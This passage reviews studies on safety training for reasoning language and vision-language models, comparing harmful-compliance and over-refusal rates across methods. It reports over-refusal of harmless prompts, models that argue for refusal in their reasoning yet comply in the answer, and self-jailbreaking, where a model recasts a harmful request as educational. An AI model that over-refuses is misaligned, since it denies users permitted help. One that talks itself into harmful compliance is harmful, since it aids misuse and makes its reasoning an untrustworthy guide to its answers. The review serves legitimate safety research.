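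STAR-1 made Qwen3-8B far more cautious, but it raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to 71.7%. SafeKey, which uses STAR-1's examples, did almost the same. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its own safety rules, and the R1 traces used in this later training follow different rules in a different style. Training on them may have replaced the model's original behavior with something less strict. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own traces, made GPT-OSS-20B somewhat more cautious.

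In most cases, the methods that insert text meant to make a model think harder about safety reduced the number of times a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, by as much as 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. An opening reminder seems to push the reasoning towards refusal more than it prompts the model to weigh the request.

#### Better judgment or just more refusals

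When a model's harmful-compliance rate falls and its over-refusal rate rises, it may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only be refusing more of everything. Comparing it with a model that refuses at random helps distinguish the two. The original Qwen3-8B would have to refuse 41% of the requests it currently answers to raise its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. If it chose those requests at random, its harmful-compliance rate would fall from 86.9% to 51.2%. ThinkSafe lowered it to 30.9% at the same over-refusal rate, so the added refusals targeted harmful requests better than chance.

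| Model and method | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 35.0% | 34.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 44.6% | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 45.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAIR | 45.3% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath | 71.9% | 31.9% | 21.6% |

STAIR did slightly worse than random refusals on Qwen3-8B. SafePath did much worse than random refusals on Phi-4-Reasoning, where its additional refusals fell more heavily on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. PSR and SafeRemind also did worse than random refusals on that model.

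The same calculation can be done in reverse for STAR-1 on GPT-OSS-20B. If the original model had answered a random two thirds of the prompts it refused, its over-refusal rate would have matched the rate after STAR-1, and its harmful-compliance rate would have been about 76%. The harmful-compliance rate after STAR-1 was 71.7%, only slightly better than overriding two thirds of the refusals at random.

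Doing better than random refusals is a low standard. Even an unchanged model can partly distinguish more suspicious requests from less suspicious ones, so a developer could beat random refusals by lowering the model's threshold for refusing, without improving its ability to tell requests apart. A fairer baseline would be the original model with its threshold lowered to match the safety-trained model's over-refusal rate, but the comparison does not include one.

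### Why the original studies report less over-refusal

Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate only from 0.4% to 1.2%, while Ri and colleagues found a rise from 6.0% to 44.6%. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains most of the difference. Lee and colleagues used XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Qwen3-8B already answers nearly all of them, so the increase amounts to two more refusals.

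For example, suppose prompts are scored from 0 to 100 for how suspicious they look, and training lowers the score above which a model refuses from 80 to 50. If the harmless prompts in an easy test all score below 40, that test will show no over-refusal. The same model might refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in a harder test, where they score between 30 and 80.

The scoring also differs. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard both to filter the training examples and to judge harmful answers afterwards, which may favour ThinkSafe. Ri and colleagues used four guard models to count refusals, so any reply that did not refuse counted as compliance, even if it was harmless.

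Two studies found very different over-refusal rates on XSTest with the same model, prompts and training examples. Zhu and colleagues found that training the 7B distilled model on STAR-1 raised its rate from 16.8% to 42.0%, while Lee and colleagues found a rise from 1.2% to 2.4%. Zhu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which probably explains why the model scored 16.8% even before this training. They also updated all the model's parameters, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

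Over-refusal depends on the model as well as the repair. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defences for language models in general and reports that some varied widely from one model to another, so a low over-refusal rate on one model is weak evidence that the same repair will do as well on the next. Even light training can cause a lot of over-refusal if the examples are blunt enough. Training Qwen3-8B on DirectRefusal with LoRA hardly affected its reasoning but raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 0.4% to 37.6%. Huang and colleagues had not measured over-refusal, so *Safety Tax* may have missed some of the damage from safety training.

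### Whether any method improves both rates

Safety training clearly improves a model if it reduces either harmful output or refusals of harmless prompts without noticeably increasing the other. The test should use harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones, and judges that played no part in the training. It should also measure reasoning ability, and a team that did not develop the training method should run it.

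Ri and colleagues compared nine methods, three of which (SafeRemind, ThinkSafe and RAPO) date from 2026. None of these three passed. ThinkSafe came closest on Phi-4-Reasoning, where it reduced harmful compliance by 6.5 points but raised over-refusal by 2.3 points.

PreSafe was not in that comparison. In their own tests, Chen and colleagues found that it increased refusals of harmful prompts and reduced refusals of harmless ones in two of six models. Qwen3-4B's refusals of StrongREJECT prompts rose from 74.0% to 97.1%, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 73.6% to 95.5%, and refusals of harmless ones fell from 11.8% to 10.8%, a difference of five prompts out of 500. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, which do not resemble harmful requests. A model that refuses one in ten of those would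 frustrate ordinary users, and it might refuse even more of the harmless prompts that do resemble harmful requests.

Even in its own tests, AdvChain lowered only the rate of harmful answers and not over-refusal, but the trade was a good one. In the 7B distilled model, harmful answers to StrongREJECT fell from 45.1% to 2.0%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 16.8% to 18.0%, a difference of three prompts. *SAVeR²* also reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal than other methods. The study trained models with up to 671 billion parameters, far larger than those in the other studies, but tested the largest mainly on harmful prompts.

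#### Training on pairs near the boundary

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of examples matters. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other questions about politics. They adapted ThinkSafe to political prompts and added further attempts when the model did not refuse at first.

Training only on refusals cut the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training prompts were about politics. But it also raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused from 2% to 74%. Measuring only unsafe responses would have missed this increase. The result does not show that the original ThinkSafe causes the same over-refusal, because that method also trains on harmless prompts and uses a wider range of harmful ones.

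The researchers then tried several ways to reduce over-refusal. Some versions of their training set included harmless requests with answers from SafeChain. When they replaced those answers with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. This supports the idea behind ThinkSafe that a model learns best from its own writing. However, the new answers had also passed an extra check, so their source may not be the only cause of the drop.

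Another version added harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones, with the same subject but a different purpose. The researchers tested it on 1,539 new pairs:

| Training | Refusals of the harmful request | Refusals of the harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% |

The added examples prevented about 443 mistaken refusals but led the model to answer about 64 more harmful requests. If the model had reached the same over-refusal rate by dropping refusals at random, it would have refused only about 12% of the harmful requests. The added examples must therefore have made it much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

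This is better evidence of improved judgment than a low score on XSTest, because the harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in purpose. But the same procedure generated both the training and test pairs, which covered only politics. The model may have learned to recognize the wording of harmless requests generated this way, so a stronger test would use pairs that people wrote independently on subjects not covered in training.

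## Which findings hold for models that also read images

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and developers have trained many of them to reason, as they have with text-only models. Harm can come from the words, the picture, or only the combination of the two. For example, the question "Can I cross now?" and a photograph of a red traffic light are each harmless, but answering "yes" to them together is dangerous.

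The model therefore has to notice the relevant detail and connect it to the request. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, so that the same request is safe with one picture and unsafe with the other. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had to say whether each combination was safe, without writing a reasoning trace. The models wrongly called 78 unsafe combinations safe. In 61 of those cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about the detail, such as whether the light was red.

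Text-only models often recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. The models that also read images failed one step earlier. They detected the hazard but did not classify it as unsafe. A single direction in activation space controlled this classification, and a direction computed from pairs of pictures also changed the classification in cases where only a word of the request differed. This resembles the refusal direction in chat models, although classifying a request as unsafe is not the same as refusing it.

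### Refusal after reasoning training

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five open vision-language reasoning models with the four models they were built from. GPT-4o-mini rated responses from 0 to 5 for harm, and a 4 or 5 counted as harmful compliance. The harmful compliance rate rose from 28.2% in the starting models to 59.5% in the reasoning models, an increase of 31.3 points (the abstract gives 37.44). For final answers alone, the increase was 25.9 points. Text-only models also gave more harmful answers after reasoning training.

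However, this headline result seems to come from prompts without pictures. Fang and colleagues used both plain written requests and disguised requests with pictures, but the average harm ratings of 1.43 and 3.07 that they report alongside the two rates match only the written requests. The table shows average ratings before and after reasoning training across ten harmful topics from MM-SafetyBench, a common test for vision-language models.

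| Reasoning model | Written requests | Disguised requests with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.52 → 3.62 | 3.60 → 4.24 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.52 → 3.21 | 3.60 → 3.86 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2VL | 1.16 → 3.33 | 3.93 → 4.26 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.67 → 3.41 | 3.79 → 3.69 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.26 → 1.99 | 2.55 → 3.44 |

Four of the models became less safe on written requests, by 1.7 to 2.2 points. The same four changed much less on requests with pictures, probably because their base models already did badly on those. Fang and colleagues describe Mulberry-Llama as the only model that became safer, but it became less safe on requests with pictures.

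*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about pictures. The study tested eleven reasoning models and compared seven with the models they were trained from. On three tests of disguised requests, harmful compliance rose by an average of 11.5 points. LLaVA-CoT's rate rose by 28 to 34 points, depending on the test. The rates for MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, changed least, and MM-Eureka's changed by about three points at most. But the version of MM-Eureka that Fang and colleagues tested became much less safe on written requests, so this kind of training may not reliably do less damage.

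Some of the rise in harmful compliance may come from better understanding. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared two chat models with reasoning models from related families on requests that spread their meaning over several pictures. It reports that models that understood the prompts better also complied with more of them, so some models looked safe only because they had misunderstood the requests. If reasoning training helps a model understand a disguised request, its harmful-compliance rate can rise even if its willingness to refuse has not changed. Better understanding cannot explain the results for plain written requests, which the starting models evidently understood well enough to refuse.

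Lou and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions. R1-Onevision's harmful compliance on MM-SafetyBench fell from 79.6% to 65.0%, still well above the 48.2% of its starting model under the same conditions. Most of the other models also became safer, but Llama 3.2 Vision's rate rose from 38.5% to 58.5%. Pictures therefore usually make refusal less likely, but part of R1-Onevision's harmful compliance does not depend on them.

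#### When the harm has to be inferred

In text-only tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models recognised a scattered harmful purpose better when they reasoned for longer. Lou and colleagues looked for a similar benefit on SIUO, a test that pairs pictures and questions that are safe separately but unsafe together. Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.0% to 35.9% after reasoning training, and in one example from the paper, the reasoning version identified a risk that the original did not address.

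This was an exception. Four of the seven models became less safe on SIUO, one did not change, and another improved by less than a point. R1-Onevision, one of the four, fell from 29.9% to 17.3%. A second test, MSSBench, pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe picture, so a model that always helps should score about 50%. All seven scored between 49% and 54%, so they hardly distinguished the safe pictures from the unsafe ones, with or without reasoning training.

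### Removing the reasoning

An empty reasoning trace made models much safer in Jiang and colleagues' text-only study, but it helped much less in vision-language models. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested it on open vision-language reasoning models with disguised requests in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. The average harmful-compliance rate fell from 44.0% to 31.1% with an empty trace and to 31.8% with a very short one. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems also fell, from 63.5% to 54.4% with the empty trace and to 53.0% with the short one.

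The scoring was stricter than in the text-only study, because a prompt counted as a failure if any of three responses contained harm in its trace or answer. Another likely reason is that removing the trace leaves a model with its existing tendency to refuse, which seems to be weak for requests involving a picture even before reasoning training.

### Traces that disagree with answers

In the text-only R1 models, escapes made up at most 6.5% of responses. Lou and colleagues found far more escapes on FigStep, a test of 500 requests in which the image contains the harmful content.

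| Model | Safe | Leak | Escape | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 13.6% | 14.2% | 29.4% | 42.8% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 8.4% | 4.6% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 8.8% | 6.4% | 30.2% | 54.6% |
| QVQ-Preview | 24.6% | 4.4% | 46.6% | 24.2% |
| Skywork-R1V | 9.4% | 4.8% | 37.6% | 48.2% |

About two thirds of QVQ-Preview's unsafe answers followed a safe trace. Lou and colleagues explain that the models often did not think deeply about the request, so harmful text first appeared in the answer.

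Fang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested three models on 1,000 disguised requests. In their study, 93.7% of unsafe answers followed an unsafe trace, so escapes made up only about 6%. R1-Onevision was in both studies, and escapes made up 41% of its unsafe answers in the study by Lou and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the requests and in the threshold for calling a trace unsafe. The rate of leaks is also uncertain, because Fang and colleagues give the share of unsafe traces that ended in a safe answer as 12.4%, 16.23% and 16.9% in different parts of their paper.

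#### VisionReasoner

The mismatch is even clearer when a model has to answer with a location. Robots and computer-use programs can ask a vision-language model to mark an object in a picture, then act on the coordinates. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same harmful questions, requesting either an answer in words or a point or box. Every model refused less often when it had to give a location.

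One of the five models, VisionReasoner-7B, wrote a reasoning trace before giving a location, and the researchers judged the trace separately. BBQ-V covers requests to pick out people based on a stereotype, VLSU covers direct harm such as drug use, and Asimov-2.0 covers physical danger involving robots.

| Test | Refused in words | Argued for refusal in the trace before a location | Refused to give a location |
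|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-V | 86.1% | 64.5% | 0.6% |
| VLSU | 41.0% | 12.5% | 3.9% |
| Asimov-2.0 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

On BBQ-V, the model argued for refusal and then marked somebody anyway in at least 63.9% of cases. Adding safety instructions raised the share of traces that argued for refusal to as much as 68.1%, but the model still refused to give a location less than 1% of the time. One version of the instructions let the model refuse by giving dummy coordinates, so the lack of a way to refuse cannot fully explain the low refusal rate.

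On VLSU and Asimov-2.0, the model's reasoning seldom favored refusal. The mismatch is therefore specific to BBQ-V in this one model, and may not be typical of vision-language reasoning models. The researchers ran the two commercial models with reasoning disabled, and the other two open models wrote no separate reasoning trace.

Shayegani and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in text, while training on locations teaches them to produce coordinates. They tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote no reasoning trace. The model refused at most 3% of harmful location requests when its safety examples contained only written answers, compared with 71% to 94% when they contained only location requests. Training on location requests also led it to refuse more often in words. Training VisionReasoner on refusals that kept the trace and gave dummy coordinates narrowed the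 gap between how often it argued for refusal in its trace and how often it refused in its answer. On BBQ-V, these rates were 94.6% and 83.8% after training.

#### Detecting harmful traces

A guard model that reads only text can miss what makes a trace harmful. In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose trace includes instructions for getting past the lock on an electrical distribution box, but whose answer recommends a professional. A guard that checks only the question and answer misses those instructions, and one that reads the trace without the picture lacks the information that the box is off limits to the public.

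Their guard model reads the picture, question, trace and answer together. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe reasoning was 93.1 on 2,000 test cases whose labels three experts had checked. That score may overstate how well it would work in practice. Half of the cases closely resembled the training data, and more than half were harmful or potentially harmful, a much larger share than in ordinary use.

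### Stepping in early

Ri and colleagues found that text-only models' answers were mostly consistent after a fifth of the reasoning trace. The closest experiment with images is by Ghosal and colleagues, who intervened while the model was reasoning. Their method, SafeThink, uses Llama Guard to score the trace at each step. If the score is too low, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

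SafeThink lowered average harmful compliance from 44.0% to 5.3% and left accuracy on visual mathematics almost unchanged. The researchers then limited it to the first few steps. In three models, each on a different test, most of the improvement came within one to three steps, and later corrections added little.

This result is consistent with an early decision but does not prove one. Ghosal and colleagues did not test a reminder given only near the end of the trace, which might also have worked. The reminder's success also shows that new text can still change the outcome after the trace has begun. A safety-related opening had a similar effect in the text-only models.

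Phrases that mentioned safety brought the traces up to the required safety score, but "Wait, think again" did not. The gains from forcing text-only models to keep reasoning may therefore not carry over to vision-language models. Ghosal and colleagues also let three models try the next step up to 20 times without a reminder and kept the safest attempt. On average it still scored too low, so chance variation between traces seldom led to a safe one for these prompts.

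Shayegani and colleagues measured VisionReasoner's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning trace begins, on a scale where typical harmless written requests score 0 and typical harmful ones score 1. Harmful requests for a location averaged only 0.08. After the model was trained on written refusals, they averaged 0.49, while harmless location requests rose only from 0.04 to 0.11. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore changed along with the model's behaviour, but the researchers compared averages and did not test whether the activations could predict individual refusals.

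Ghosal and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests. A reminder to think safely made text-only models refuse more of these requests, and good mathematics scores do not rule out the same problem in models that also read images.

### Training with safety reasoning

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *SafeCoT*, but they trained ordinary vision-language models to give a short reason before refusing, not to reason at length. One version used stock reasons based on the type of risk. In the other, a model wrote a reason for each picture and question. Half of the training data was ordinary picture tasks. The table shows the results on MSSBench, as judged by a language model.

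| Training | Llama 3.2 Vision, harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Qwen2-VL, harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 1.3% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Refusals without reasons | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 92.2% |
| Stock reasons | 48.3% | 33.0% | 20.6% | 59.6% |
| Reasons written for each case | 33.7% | 25.5% | 53.2% | 21.4% |

Training on bare refusals made both models refuse almost everything, yet the Llama model trained this way still accepted 98% of ordinary picture tasks. An easy test of over-refusal can therefore miss the problem, as it can in text-only models.

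Giving reasons prevented this collapse, but both models still refused far more harmless requests than before training. The Llama model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It complied with 33.7% of harmful requests and refused 25.5% of harmless ones. If it had reached that over-refusal rate by refusing at random, it would have complied with about 66% of harmful requests. These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. When responses were scored by searching for refusal phrases, the same model's harmful compliance was 65% and its over-refusal was 9.3%.

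Lou and colleagues trained reasoning models on examples that paired safe answers with reasoning traces DeepSeek-R1 had written using safety guidelines. This training lowered R1-Onevision's harmful compliance on FigStep from 72.2% to 15.8%. Training on the safe answers alone lowered it to 20.8%. On MM-SafetyBench, training on answers alone worked better (16.4% compared with 21.8%), so much of the benefit came from the safe answers. After training with traces, unsafe traces almost disappeared, but escapes, in which an unsafe answer follows a safe trace, still made up 15.6% of FigStep responses and nearly all of the remaining unsafe answers.

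The same training data can also cause a lot of over-refusal. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on it, and refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench, a test of oversensitivity, rose from 27.0% to 68.7%. Training on VLGuard, an older set of short safe answers, raised them to 98.3%.

Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model describes the picture, then judges the picture, the words and the combination separately before it answers. If the output has the required format:

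reward = ½ × label score + ½ × behaviour score

The label score is 0 if the model misjudges the combination of picture and words. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for judging the picture correctly and 0.25 for judging the words correctly. The behaviour score is 1 if the model judges the combination correctly and then refuses or helps as it should. The total is the average of the two scores, so a model that misjudges only the picture earns ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875.

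With this training, over-refusal fell slightly to 24.3%, and the model's safety score on SIUO rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. None of the nine text-only methods that Ri and colleagues compared improved both rates in any model. But Rong and colleagues tested their own method, and their training rewarded refusals containing stock phrases, so an independent test would be more convincing. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) proposes a similar reward for detecting harmful combinations of pictures and captions, because training on labels alone transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

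### Findings that remain untested with images

As of December 2026, several findings from text-only models seem to have no published equivalent for vision-language reasoning models. No study has switched one model's reasoning on and off and measured its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests that include images. The experiments on empty reasoning traces covered only harmful requests and mathematics.

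Researchers also have not sampled many traces for the same picture and request to find out how often the outcome depends on the trace, or on which sentence in it. They have not tracked a refusal signal through the trace either, so it is unknown whether these models show the refusal cliff or the refusal valley.

Self-jailbreaking has only anecdotal support. Lou and colleagues give examples in which a model identified a harmful purpose, then treated the request as educational or humorous and complied. They did not count these cases, and nobody has replaced the excuses in the model's reasoning to see whether its answers change. For models that read images, such a test would also have to distinguish excuses from misread images, since a model that misreads a picture may describe a dangerous request as harmless by mistake.
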